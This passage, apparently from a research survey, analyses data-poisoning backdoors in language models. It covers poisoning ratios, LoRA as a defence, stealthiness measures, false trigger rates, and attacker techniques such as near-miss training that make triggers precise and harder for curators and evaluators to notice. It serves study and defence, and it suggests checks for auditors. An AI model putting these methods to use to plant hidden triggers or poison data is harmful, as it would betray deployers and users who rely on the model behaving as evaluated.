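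Clean examples that contain the trigger are a different matter. Suppose the trigger appears in a poisoned examples with the attacker's answer and in b clean examples with some other answer, and the model has nothing else to tell them apart. The loss is lowest when the model gives the attacker's answer with probability

ca / (ca + b)

where c is again the coefficient on the poisoned loss. If 50 poisoned examples and 50 clean ones share the trigger and c is 1, the probability is 50%. Adding a million examples without the trigger does not change it. The share that matters is the share of poisoned examples among those with the trigger, and the poisoning rate of the whole dataset can be a poor guide to it.

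A model can also use the rest of the text, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the effect. Wen and colleagues tested it by mixing in correctly labeled examples that met their length condition. Raising the number of these examples from 20 to 100 lowered the ASR from 96.9% to 78.1% when the trigger required one exact length, but only from 98.0% to 94.9% when it accepted any length above a threshold. The broader trigger gave the model more varied evidence for the backdoor, which probably made the backdoor harder to contradict.

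A semantically consistent trigger, such as a common task prompt or an informal style, is much more likely than a nonsense string to appear in other people's data. If other contributors used the trigger prompt for every class, the attacker would presumably need more poisoned examples to outweigh theirs. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 therefore cannot be assumed to apply to natural triggers. ProAttack avoids this problem because the attacker chooses every prompt in the dataset.

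### Very high poisoning ratios

An attacker who builds the model can poison as much of the data as they like. Das and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to give biased answers at poisoning ratios of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. They report that most attacks became more effective as the ratio increased, unlike in earlier work, where effectiveness levelled off.

The table gives the results for attacks meant to produce negative answers about OpenAI. GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. These scores measure negativity, so they are not attack success rates (ASRs).

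| Attack | 5% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack (several trigger words must appear together) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| EmbedX (trigger words with specially tuned internal representations) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 2's own slanted answers | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
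| Preference training (the model learns to favour slanted answers over normal ones) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Only the Composite Backdoor Attack improves steadily as the share of poisoned examples rises. Virtual prompt injection was already at its most effective at 5%. Das and colleagues suggest that it did well because GPT-4 wrote its training answers, in which case the quality of the poisoned examples mattered more than their share. On questions about Joe Biden, preference training became less effective, falling from 0.61 at a ratio of 5% to 0.43 at 100%. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, that some attacks keep improving well beyond 5% while others do not.

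The jump in ordinary fine-tuning at 100% poisoned data is hard to interpret. With no clean examples in the training set, the model has no data from which to learn to limit the bias to one topic. The test questions were all about that topic, so a model that had become negative about everything could have received the same score.

These results also do not contradict the 250-document study. Das and colleagues attribute the gains to the larger amount of poisoned data in the training set, meaning the number of poisoned examples. But the number and the share of poisoned examples rose together in their experiments, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

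### Learning rate and timing

Two training runs with the same data and the same w can produce backdoors of different strength. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on datasets of 1,000 examples while varying the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. At the highest rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for an ASR above 80%, while the lowest rate, a sixteenth of the highest, required 90. Llama 3.1 8B also needed more poisoned examples at lower rates. A defender who does the training could use a low rate to make poisoning harder, but the model would also learn its intended task more slowly, and extra passes through the data might cancel the benefit.

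How poisoned examples are spread through training also matters. A model processes examples in batches and updates its weights after each batch. In the Pythia experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a large part (up to half) of each poisoned batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but they did not test this directly. They expect poisoned examples in real attacks to be spread too thinly for this effect to appear.

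Clean data that comes after the poisoned data can weaken a backdoor much more than clean data mixed in with it. When Llama was trained on all its poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the ASR dropped almost to zero. The rule that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data therefore holds best when they are scattered throughout training.

### Low-rank training as a limit

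A defender who trains the model can also limit how much it is able to change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each of the model's large weight matrices as it is and learns a small addition to it:

W′ = W + sBA

Here W is the original d × d matrix, s is a scaling factor, and B and A are two narrow matrices of sizes d × r and r × d, where r is the rank. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many.

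The journal version of the ProAttack paper proposes LoRA as a defence, on the reasoning that linking a trigger to a label requires changing the model more than a low rank allows. Help Net Security reports that low-rank training substantially reduced attack success on several datasets, with little loss of clean accuracy, but that attack success rose again at higher ranks. Two other methods that train few parameters had similar effects. However, the researchers designed the defence for clean-label attacks, and Zhao Shuai cautioned that the right rank depends on the task.

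Lelle's results partly support the idea, even though that attack changed the labels. With 25 poisoned examples, the ASR averaged 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy was between 95% and 97% at all three ranks, so the lower rank weakened the backdoor without harming the task. The ASR at rank 8 is close to the 56% that rank 16 reached with 19 poisoned examples. This suggests that an attacker needs more poisoned examples at a lower rank, and that adding them might overcome the effect of the lower rank.

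Wen and colleagues found that low-rank fine-tuning gave no protection. Their length-based backdoor reached an ASR of 100% at ranks 8, 16 and 32, slightly above the 96.9% it reached when they trained the whole model. A stronger training signal may explain this result. ProAttack's correct labels make its signal weak, and Lelle used just enough poison to succeed at rank 16. Wen and colleagues changed the labels and may have used more poison than they needed. Differences between the models and tasks could also have contributed.

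Rank 8 is therefore not a safe setting in general. A defender could check a chosen rank by planting a harmless test backdoor and measuring how often it works, although the result would apply only to attacks of similar strength. Defenders can also choose the rank only if they do the training themselves, because a downloaded adapter has whatever rank its maker chose.

### When the base model is already poisoned

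LoRA changes a model only slightly, which makes a new backdoor harder to learn but can also leave an old one in place. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) further trained poisoned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA on clean data. On SST-2 reviews with a rare word as the trigger, the ASR was still at least 99.7% for all three models after LoRA training. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 78% for BERT, 34% for LLaMA and 14% for RoBERTa. But on COLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, the ASR stayed above 98% even after full fine-tuning, for every model and both triggers they tried.

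Luong and Chen argue that low rank is not the main cause. In their account, LoRA's changes are too weak and point in the wrong directions. They measure the strength of a matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input. In a simplified version of their analysis, the poisoned model prefers the attacker's answer on a triggered input by bσ_base. The symbol σ_base is the strength of the original weights, and b is how much of that strength works for the backdoor. The LoRA update pushes back by at least saσ_update, where a is how far the update favours the correct answer after allowing for its own response to the trigger. The correct answer wins when

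s > (b / a) × (σ_base / σ_update)

If b is 0.5, a is 0.25 and the original weights are ten times as strong as the update, s has to exceed 20. In the models Luong and Chen examined, the update was far weaker than the original weights in every layer. The attacker had poisoned these models on tasks similar to the new ones, so they already did fairly well before any further training, with BERT scoring 86% on one set of customer reviews. They had little left to learn from the clean data, and LoRA made only small changes.

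The analysis assumes a simple linear classifier, but the results of an experiment on LLaMA are consistent with the analysis. When Luong and Chen scaled up a LoRA update after training, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. Scaling the update up too far also lowered clean accuracy, because it amplified everything the update had learned.

Whether a defender should use low-rank training depends on which part of the supply chain they distrust. It makes most sense when the base model is trusted and the data is not. If the data is clean but the base model is untrusted, low-rank training is likely to preserve any existing backdoor. Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, makes LoRA rely less on the original weights during training, steers its changes away from those weights' main directions, and then scales the changes up. It cut LLaMA's ASR on SST-2 from 100%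 to 2.3%, but on COLA, with a full sentence as the trigger, it left the ASR at 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa.

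## What it means for a backdoor to be stealthy

Papers on backdoors use "stealthy" in at least five senses. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models and found that some used the word for poison that is hard to detect and others for poisoning only a small share of the data. Each sense has its own measures, and a different person would notice if an attack were not stealthy in that sense.

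| What stays inconspicuous | Usual measures | Who could notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned text | Perplexity, grammar errors, human judgement | A data curator, or a deployer who screens inputs |
| The amount of poison | Number of poisoned examples, poisoning rate | A data curator |
| Ordinary performance | Clean accuracy | An evaluator |
| Activation without the exact trigger | False trigger rate, leakage rate | A user, or an evaluator who tries similar prompts |
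| The inside of the model | Differences from a clean model in weights or internal activity | A model auditor |

Fendley and colleagues define seven measures for comparing attacks, but none of the seven is specifically about false activation.

### Natural-looking text

Perplexity is a common automatic measure of whether text looks natural. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

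perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every word in a ten-word review has a probability of 1 in 50, the review's perplexity is 50. Adding a nonsense word with a probability of one in a million raises it to 123, if the other probabilities stay the same. Adding a fluent seven-word sentence instead, with a probability of 1 in 10 for each word, lowers it to 26. Strange words therefore raise perplexity, but fluent text that is irrelevant to the review may not.

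Xie and colleagues compared their own attack, CSI, with three others on SST-2 film reviews. BToP and a later attack called Notable insert rare words, while ProAttack and CSI use natural prompts.

| Attack | Rise in perplexity | Rise in grammar errors | Similarity to the original text (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 365.91 | 0.47 | 79.62 |
| BToP | 72.59 | 0.37 | 79.66 |
| ProAttack | 9.47 | 0.42 | 81.52 |
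| CSI | 12.25 | 0.24 | 81.52 |

Perplexity clearly separates the natural prompts from the inserted words, but the other measures do not. ProAttack added slightly more grammar errors than BToP, and all four similarity scores were within two points of each other. Low perplexity also doesn't indicate how precisely a backdoor activates. On the same reviews, prompts that only resembled ProAttack's trigger produced the attacker's answer about 76% of the time.

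### What human readers notice

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) checked automatic measures against human judgement. Seven native English speakers looked for suspicious texts in a mix of 200 clean film reviews and 200 poisoned ones, 20 from each of ten attacks. The attack invisibility rate is the share of poisoned texts that the readers missed. The table shows five of the attacks, with success rates at a poisoning rate of 5%.

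| Change to the review | Change in perplexity | Attack invisibility rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence inserted | −123.2 | 22% | 96% |
| Rewritten in biblical style | −270.7 | 36% | 99.6% |
| Rewritten with a set sentence structure | −196.5 | 38% | 81% |
| Rewritten as a tweet | −244.7 | 54% | 96% |
| Paraphrased in no particular style | −266.9 | 94% | 11% |

The inserted sentence was the easiest to spot, although it lowered perplexity and kept the text closest to the original on both similarity scores in the main comparison. The biblical rewrites and the plain paraphrases had almost the same effect on perplexity, but readers missed 36% of the biblical texts and 94% of the paraphrases. The paraphrases were hard to spot mainly because they had no distinctive trigger, which is also why they hardly worked as an attack.

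The attack proposed by You and Lowd used a single feature of a style, such as informal wording, instead of the whole style. Readers missed 45% to 76% of its texts, depending on the feature, and its attack success rate was 72% to 99.8%. An attack can therefore be both fairly effective and fairly hard to notice.

The readers also labelled the sentiment of a sample of the texts. All the attacks were supposed to be clean-label, but the readers agreed with the labels of reviews rewritten with a set sentence structure only 18% of the time, compared with 93% for clean reviews. The rewriting had often lost the original meaning, so wrong labels may have helped this attack succeed.

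The study was small, and its conditions made detection easier. Half of the texts were poisoned, and the readers had practised on examples with explanations. A curator who expects few or no poisoned texts would probably miss more of them.

In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap between automatic and human judgement. They showed 34 people sets of five texts and asked which one was poisoned, so chance accuracy was 20%. When the trigger was an irrelevant sentence, 97% chose correctly, although a perplexity filter caught only 3% of the poisoned inputs. When the sentence suited the subject, 44% chose correctly. People did worse than chance on the two backdoors triggered by a topic.

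### Few poisoned examples

A small amount of poison is less likely to appear in the sample that a curator reads. If the poisoning rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen examples include at least one poisoned one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 200 examples, this is 87% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 18% at 0.1%.

The curator also has to recognise the poison. If they miss a share m of the poisoned examples they read, the chance of catching at least one is

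1 − (1 − p(1 − m))ⁿ

At a poisoning rate of 1%, a curator who reads 200 examples as alertly as You and Lowd's readers has a 79% chance of catching an inserted sentence but only a 12% chance of catching a plain paraphrase. The poisoning rate alone therefore does not show how well an attack would survive a manual check.

The number of poisoned examples matters more than the poisoning rate to a curator who can sort the whole dataset by prompt, as in the ProAttack example.

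### Unchanged clean accuracy

Most attacks pass the clean-accuracy test, so it does little to distinguish them. In You and Lowd's main comparison, none of the five attacks changed clean accuracy by more than about two percentage points on any of the three datasets. In Xie and colleagues' tests with BERT on SST-2, the clean model scored 91.61% and the four backdoored models scored between 90.80% and 91.63%, partly because they tuned the training to raise the attack success rate while keeping the loss of clean accuracy within 2%.

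An evaluator would struggle to notice such small differences. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 reviews, so a score near 92% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way from sampling alone. The evaluator would also need a similar unpoisoned model for comparison, and someone who downloaded a finished model may not have one.

### False trigger rate and leakage rate

Users may notice a backdoor that activates at the wrong time. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the false trigger rate (FTR) to measure this. The paper separately measured stealth towards the people who deploy a system, using how often a perplexity check finds the trigger.

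Let S be a piece of text that resembles the trigger but is not the trigger. The researcher adds S to every test input whose correct label is not the attacker's target label, and calculates

FTR(S) = inputs that the model then assigns to the target label / all inputs tested

The FTR of a backdoor is the average over several such texts. Yang and colleagues used parts of the trigger that people might plausibly write. They added these to the test inputs because a test set may have too few inputs that already contain them, and using only those would mean testing each text on a different set of inputs.

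In one experiment, the trigger was a long sentence added to film reviews. The attack success rate (ASR) was 96%, and accuracy on clean reviews was within 0.1 points of a clean model's. Three shorter versions of the sentence produced the attacker's answer on 94%, 93% and 40% of reviews, for an average false trigger rate (FTR) of 76%. A clean model gave the same answer about 6% of the time, so the backdoor accounts for about 69 percentage points of the FTR.

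Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) propose the same correction for the ASR in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. On OLID's offensive posts, CSI had an FTR of 16.7%, lower than a clean BERT's 19.7%, so there is no sign of false activation.

The FTR also depends heavily on which texts the researcher tries, as the range from 40% to 94% shows. Xie and colleagues averaged the three highest rates among their candidate texts, which makes an attack look less precise than averaging all the rates would. FTRs from different papers are comparable only if the researchers chose their texts in a similar way.

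The leakage rate is the share of inputs containing nothing like the trigger that still produce the attacker's output. Papers often give it another name. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a "false positive rate" of 0.1% to 1.2%, measured on 5,000 general requests for each backdoored model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) distinguishes "robust inputs", where a slight variation of the trigger still works, from "side-effect inputs", which have no trigger but get a different output from the one a clean model would give. Side effects are a broader category than leakage because they can include any change in output.

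Both rates are needed to estimate how often users would see something wrong. If a share q of N requests contains text that resembles the trigger, and none contains the trigger itself, the expected number of false activations is

N × (q × FTR + (1 − q) × leakage rate)

Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests a day and 2% of them resemble the trigger. If the backdoor activates on 50% of those (the false triggered rate, or FTR) and on 0.1% of the rest (the leakage rate), users would see about 100 false activations from similar prompts and 10 from unrelated ones. The leakage rate matters more for a nonsense trigger, because almost no requests resemble it, while the FTR matters more for an ordinary task prompt, which many requests may resemble.

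Some papers use "FTR" for false activations both on clean inputs and on inputs that contain part of the trigger. Chen and colleagues define it in their main text as the ASR on "trigger-free inputs", but their appendix includes inputs with partial triggers. One of their comparison attacks targeted an adapter that masks personal information. The poisoned adapter masked 95.7% of the items on an ordinary test, the same as the clean one, but its FTR was 61%. If it had leaked information that often on ordinary documents, its masking score would have been much lower, so most of the false activations presumably came from partial triggers. An operator who took the 61% for a leakage rate on ordinary documents would expect the backdoor to be much easier to notice than it is.

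### Activation at growing distance from the trigger

Chen and colleagues also measured how activation changes as the input becomes less like the trigger. For a sentence trigger, they counted the edits between an altered version and the original, then divided by the number needed to delete the whole sentence. A distance of 0 is the exact trigger and 1 is no trigger. For a topic trigger, they compared the numerical representations of different names and rescaled the results. With Joe Biden as the trigger, Kamala Harris was at a distance of 0.28, Elon Musk at 0.88 and Henry Kissinger at 1.

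Chen and colleagues plotted the FTR against distance and calculated the area under the curve (FTR-AUC). A small area means that the backdoor stops activating soon after the input departs from the trigger. The area is more informative than a single FTR, but a given distance means something different for each type of trigger. At a distance of 1, an input for a sentence trigger no longer contains the sentence, while an input for a topic trigger is still about a well-known public figure. A backdoor that rarely works would also have a small area, and Chen and colleagues left one attack out of the comparison because its ASR was low.

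Another measure, LogitBias, can detect a tendency toward the attacker's output that is too weak to show in the generated text. It is the average increase, relative to the clean model, in the probability of words associated with the attacker's output when the exact trigger is absent. Calculating it requires the clean model and a list of those words, so it is more useful to a researcher who planted the backdoor than to an auditor looking for one.

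Chen and colleagues describe their attack as highly stealthy, mainly by comparison with earlier attacks. On a general chatbot, its false trigger rate (FTR) was 35%, compared with 78% for one earlier method and zero for a clean chatbot. A user who asked about other public figures might still notice hostile answers.

### Weights and internal activity

A model auditor can look for signs of a backdoor that never appear in ordinary outputs. The auditor can check whether triggered inputs form a separate group in the model's internal representations, like the extra group ProAttack produced, or examine the model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, although attackers who adapted to the method could defeat it.

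*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of these traces, covering ten attacks on image classifiers. It measures how much each attack changed the image, how far it separated internal representations, and how strongly it concentrated the backdoor in particular parts of the network. No type of attack did well on all three. Attacks with barely visible triggers often left clear traces inside the model, while clean-label attacks left small traces in the weights but needed larger changes to the image. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) also notes that invisible triggers can stand out more in a model's internal representations than visible ones.

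Tajalli and colleagues warn that a small trace may only mean that the attack failed to plant a working backdoor. They also found that some attacks change the training images less than the images that later activate the backdoor, so a curator and a deployer could reach different conclusions about the same attack. These results may not carry over to text, but the text experiments show similar disagreements between measures. A claim that an attack is stealthy is therefore incomplete without the observer and the measure, for example that trained readers missed 64% of the poisoned reviews.

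## False activation and other side effects of a stronger backdoor

Giving poisoned prompts more weight usually makes a backdoor more reliable, but it may also make it easier to notice. The training data doesn't mark which part of a poisoned prompt is the trigger, so if the trigger is an ordinary question about a film review, the model can link the attacker's answer to the whole question, to some of its words or to the general way it asks for a judgement. More weight strengthens all of these links, including those to words that other prompts share. People who write similar prompts then get wrong answers, and some will report the fault.

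This argument assumes that the model does not learn to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. Researchers have tried training models to distinguish them, with mixed results.

### A toy model of the trade-off

Suppose the probability that a model gives the attacker's target answer is

probability = sigmoid(ws − 3)

where s is the prompt's similarity to the trigger, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the trigger itself). Here w is the strength of the link the model has learned, not the weight of the poisoned examples in the training loss. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and equals 50% when x is 0.

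| Similarity to the trigger (s) | w = 4 | w = 8 | w = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 55% | 97% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Doubling the strength from 4 to 8 raises the attack success rate (ASR) by 26 percentage points but raises false activation on a fairly similar prompt by 48 points. Doubling it again to 16 adds less than one point to the ASR, which is already near its maximum, but adds 42 points to false activation on a prompt with a similarity of only 0.4. Unrelated prompts get the target answer 5% of the time at all three strengths. The false trigger rate (FTR) can therefore rise while clean accuracy and the leakage rate stay the same.

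The toy model is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. Its main simplification is that training changes w but never s. A real model could learn to treat a similar prompt as almost unrelated to the trigger. With w at 8, the false activation rate on that prompt would fall to 10% if its similarity dropped to 0.1.

Some evidence suggests that real backdoors spread across the words of a trigger in this way. Yang and colleagues examined attention, which is how much a model draws on each word when it processes a text, in BERT models that classified film reviews. Adding a long, neutral sentence to a review hardly changed a clean model's attention. In a model with that sentence as its trigger, the position BERT uses for its final decision drew almost entirely on the trigger. When only part of the sentence was present, that part still received a large share of the attention.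 They infer that the backdoor may activate once enough of the trigger's words appear. Attention does not prove that those words decided the answer, but the pattern is consistent with the high false trigger rates they measured.

### How ProAttack responds to similar prompts

Xie and colleagues ran the main test of false activation with an ordinary task prompt. They backdoored a BERT model trained on the SST-2 film reviews using ProAttack, which makes the wording of the task the trigger. In this case, the trigger was a plain question about the sentiment of a sentence. They then added each of three similar prompts, all commonly used for this task, to reviews whose correct label was not the attacker's target.

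| Prompt | Target answers from a clean model | Target answers from the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 11.2% | 99.78% |
| The trigger without one of its middle words | 11.03% | 99.01% |
| An instruction in place of the question | 10.77% | 96.60% |
| The trigger without its first word | 6.36% | 77.52% |

An earlier version of the paper by Xie and colleagues includes another shortened prompt, which produced the target answer 93.86% of the time.

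The backdoored model's clean accuracy was as high as the clean model's. But if an evaluator had run the same test with the first of the similar prompts, the model would have classified nearly every negative review as positive, and its accuracy on a balanced test set would have been about 50%. Evaluators can check for this by repeating an accuracy test with several reasonable prompt wordings, which takes little effort and does not require knowing the trigger.

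The number of words a prompt shares with the trigger does not explain how often it produced the target answer. Two of the prompts each omit one word of the trigger, but one produced the target answer 99% of the time and the other 78%. The instruction shares less wording with the trigger than either of these, but produced the target answer 97% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the prompt closest in wording to a suspected trigger will be the most likely to reveal a backdoor.

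The three prompts in the table have an average FTR of 91%, but in the paper's main comparison ProAttack averages 76% on the same model and dataset. Xie and colleagues do not explain the difference. Both figures are far above the clean model's rate of about 10%.

These results show that a strong backdoor can activate on similar prompts, but they don't show that its strength is the cause. Varying the amount of poison provides more relevant evidence. When Xie and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate, the ASR and FTR both fell, on SST-2 and on the OLID dataset of offensive posts. They credit part of the fall in FTR to correctly labelled examples with prompts similar to the trigger, which they had added to the training data. By default they added these in the same proportion as the poisoned examples, so lowering the poisoning rate reduced both. The result therefore supports the trade-off but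 doesn't isolate the effect of the poison.

Souly and colleagues tested close to the maximum weight by training Pythia, the model they had taught to switch from English to German, on up to ten batches that contained only poisoned examples. Accuracy on prompts without a trigger did not change, but the model began to switch language on some prompts with a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text soon corrected most of these errors, while the backdoor faded slowly. An evaluator who tested the model only at the end of training could therefore find few false activations even though the backdoor still worked.

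### What users would notice

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 negative reviews, and ten of them come with the least sensitive of Xie and colleagues' three similar prompts. At a false positive rate of 77.52%, the backdoored model would label about 7.8 of those ten as positive, on average. A clean model would label about 0.6 of them as positive.

Those seven extra errors would be hard to notice in the total. A model with 91.6% accuracy would already misclassify about 83 of the other 990 reviews, assuming it makes mistakes equally often on positive and negative reviews. The backdoor would raise the total from about 84 to 91. The number of errors would normally vary by about nine from one set of 1,000 reviews to the next, so an operator who watched only the overall error rate would have no reason to investigate.

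The errors would be obvious if the operator grouped them by prompt. The model would get about eight of the ten reviews with the similar prompt wrong. A clean model with a 6.36% error rate on that prompt would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of making eight or more mistakes in ten. The operator would need logged prompts and the right answers, but not many examples.

In practice, similar prompts would probably not be spread evenly among users, because developers tend to apply one template to every input. A developer whose template was the prompt with the 77.52% rate would find the problem during testing, while others would see nothing unusual. But that developer might blame the prompt's wording, change it and never learn that the model had a backdoor.

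### Training against near-misses

An attacker can try to reduce false activation by adding correctly labeled training examples that contain a near-miss, which is a prompt similar to the trigger. Suppose 50 positive reviews carry the trigger. The attacker adds a near-miss to another 50 reviews, half positive and half negative. The words that the two prompts share now appear with a positive label in 75 of 100 reviews instead of every time. Only the complete trigger still predicts the label perfectly, so the model can reduce its training error by learning to distinguish the two prompts.

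Yang and colleagues used this approach with word triggers, and Xie and colleagues applied it to ProAttack. At poisoning rates of up to 5%, it kept ProAttack's average FTR on SST-2 below 15%, not far above a clean model's rate. However, the near-misses also reduced the ASR substantially at rates below 6%, to only about 20% at rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The clean model gave the target answer on 11% of inputs with the trigger, so the backdoor accounted for only about nine percentage points of the ASR at those three rates.

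Xie and colleagues give poisoning rates as percentages of the target class, not of the whole dataset. In a dataset split evenly between two classes, their 10% would be 5% of all examples.

The loss likely occurs because ProAttack's examples are correctly labeled, so the model can fit them largely without learning the prompt. When near-misses make the shared words less informative, the remaining distinctive part of the prompt may be too weak a signal to learn from a few dozen examples.

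Another experiment by Xie and colleagues showed the same pattern. Near-miss training lowered the FTR from 80% to 23%, but the ASR fell from 98% to 31%. With 16 training examples per class, the FTR fell from 91% to 17% and the ASR from 97% to 40%. Xie and colleagues attribute these results to SST-2, but the models' accuracy was only 76% to 79%, well below the 91% to 92% they report for SST-2 elsewhere. The settings or dataset may have been different, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of the effect is clear.

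### A more precise version of the attack

Xie and colleagues responded with a revised attack, CSI, which sharpens the contrast between the trigger and the data that carries it. It also uses near-miss training. The table compares CSI with the original ProAttack on BERT at a 10% poisoning rate. IMDB is a set of longer film reviews.

| Dataset | Clean model's FTR | ProAttack's ASR | ProAttack's FTR | CSI's ASR | CSI's FTR |
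|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10.09% | 99.78% | 75.99% | 100% | 7.60% |
| IMDB | 8.89% | 99.33% | 92.95% | 100% | 9.27% |
| OLID | 19.66% | 100% | 90.73% | 100% | 16.70% |

At this poisoning rate there is no sign of a trade-off. CSI always worked, and the near-misses produced the target answer about as often as they would with a clean model. On two datasets they did so slightly less often, perhaps because the model had trained on correctly labelled examples with similar prompts.

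The trade-off returns in a milder form when less of the training data is poisoned. On SST-2, CSI's ASR was 85% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 74% at 0.5% with an FTR below 10%. The paper's introduction gives an ASR of 96% at a rate of 1%, but doesn't name the dataset. These results are a large improvement on the 20% that ProAttack managed with near-miss training. But Xie and colleagues overstate them in saying that they effectively resolve the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth, since the attack still loses a quarter of its success at the lowest rate.

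The low FTRs may also not extend to every kind of similar prompt. Xie and colleagues measured the FTR mainly with shortened versions of the trigger, the same kind of prompt they had trained the model to ignore. A paraphrase could activate the backdoor more often.

Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in LoRA adapters, where heavily poisoned adapters tended to overfit and to perform worse at their ordinary task. Their attack combines such an adapter with a clean one. A larger contribution from the poisoned adapter tends to raise both the ASR and the FTR. For four adapters, they report an FTR 50% to 70% lower than that of earlier attacks, with a comparable ASR. The attacker can adjust the balance between ASR and FTR after training, but the trade-off remains.

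### Rewordings and leakage in larger models

BERT is small and old, but studies have found that, with some kinds of backdoor, larger models also tend to confuse similar prompts.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misbehave more widely. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B so that this misbehaviour depended on a phrase about ducks. The exact phrase produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time and a different phrase about ducks did so 23.8% of the time, so a similar phrase can be at least as effective as the trigger.

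The paper contrasts this result with classical backdoors, which it expects a paraphrase to disable completely. ProAttack does not fit that contrast well, since replacing its question with an instruction left the rate of target answers at 97%. However, the instruction kept much of the question's wording, so this was a weaker test than a full paraphrase. The paper also found that models trained on bad financial advice misbehaved more often without the trigger than those trained on bad sports advice. It suggests this is because finance overlaps more with the model's general knowledge.

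Words other than the inserted trigger can also activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested other words on models backdoored with several attacks, and these also drew harmful responses. The position of the trigger in the prompt made little difference. The researchers conclude that the trigger in a backdoored language model is not unique. Ordinary users would encounter the backdoor this way only if they had some reason to write one of the other words, but an evaluator has more than one way to find it.

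Leakage onto unrelated prompts seems to be less common. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of poisoned language models of several sizes, most working backdoors produced the attacker's output without the trigger about as often as a clean model did. The exception was a backdoor that made models stop refusing harmful requests. In models with 8 billion and 12 billion parameters, it worked on 72% to 82% of triggered requests, but the models also complied with 23% to 45% of requests without the trigger. After an ordinary safety test, a developer would probably not release such a model, even if they did not suspect a backdoor.

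An attack can become more reliable and more precise at the same time. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* used combinations of natural words as triggers. As the number of words increased from one to five, the ASR rose and false activations on general requests fell from about 1% to 0.1%. A request is less likely to contain several particular words by chance than to contain one. Because the test used general requests, it does not show how the models would respond to a request containing most, but not all, of the trigger words.

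### Lower accuracy on the ordinary task

A stronger backdoor can also make a model worse at its intended task. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BadPrompt*, studied this with soft prompts, using RoBERTa and five datasets with 16 training examples per class. In the four two-class datasets, they poisoned between two and ten of the 32 examples (6% to 31%).

The BadPrompt paper compared five attacks and found that poisoning more examples generally raised the ASR and lowered clean accuracy for all of them. Two older attacks, BadNet and RIPPLES, started with fairly high accuracy and lost much of it. BadPrompt, the paper's own attack, lost a negligible amount, and on three of the datasets its ASR was above 97% with only two poisoned examples.

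The remaining two attacks, EP and LWS, had the highest ASRs, but their clean accuracy was close to chance, at about 50% on the two-class datasets and 20% on one with six classes. A model that can no longer do its task has not learned a hidden rule in any useful sense, so readers should always consider an ASR alongside the clean accuracy.

Part of the loss may have little to do with the trigger. Each poisoned example replaced a clean one, so a model with ten poisoned examples had only 22 clean ones to learn from. The attacker also gave every poisoned example the target label, regardless of its content. With so few examples, a model could learn from these wrong labels as well as from the trigger. Adding poisoned examples while keeping all 32 clean ones would help separate these effects.

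BadPrompt's results also support the idea that overlap with ordinary text causes errors. Cai and colleagues normally excluded triggers that the model represented similarly to texts from the other classes. When they allowed such triggers, clean accuracy on the six-class dataset fell from 85.5% to 68.1%. With a different method of training the soft prompt, allowing them lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 92.2% to 77.9%, while the ASR dropped by only about one point.

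*RAGLeak* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very different setting: backdoors that make a model disclose private text from the documents it retrieves to answer a question. It tested poisoning rates from 1% to 100%. On a healthcare dataset, the ASR rose quickly to about 90% at a poisoning rate of 40% and gained little after that, while the quality of normal answers generally continued to decline. On an email dataset, the ASR rose more gradually, but most of the increase still came by about 40%. Beyond that point, adding more poison would mostly make the model worse at its ordinary job.

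### Safety classifiers that miss more attacks

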